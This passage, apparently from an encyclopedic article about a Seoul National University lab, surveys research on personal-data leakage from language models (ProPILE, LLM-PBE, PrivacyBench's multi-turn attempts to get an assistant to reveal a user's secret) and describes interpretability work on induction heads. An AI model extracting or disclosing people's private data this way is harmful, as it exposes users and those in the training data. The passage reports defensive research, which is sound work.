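Later researchers widened the range of tests. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists ProPILE among several methods for extracting personal data. It also describes an experiment in which GPT-2 models leaked about 3% of the personal data despite differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. The toolkit in *LLM-PBE* (2024) covers more attacks and defences, and tests for leaks from customised models and private prompts as well as from the original training data.

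More recent work deals with information that people give an AI system while using it. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), one language model tries to get a personalised assistant to reveal a user's secret, such as plans for a surprise party, over several turns of conversation. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) covers systems in which a small local model removes personal details from a question before passing it to a larger remote one. Tuning the prompts automatically cut leakage from 29.1 to 11.0 for one Llama model but increased it for the Qwen models. ProPILE instead looks for personal data that a model absorbed in training.

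The laboratory also works on interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs. One example on Seoul National University's list is *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, which Eunji Kim, Yoon and four colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2025. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and predicts the word that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mina Seo of Busan", the head favours "Busan" after a second "Mina Seo of". A reader can trace such a prediction to the earlier passage, which is rarely possible with a large neural network. Eunji Kim, who now works at Amazon, is the first author. Yoon is fifth of six, so the order of names gives little indication of who supervised the work.
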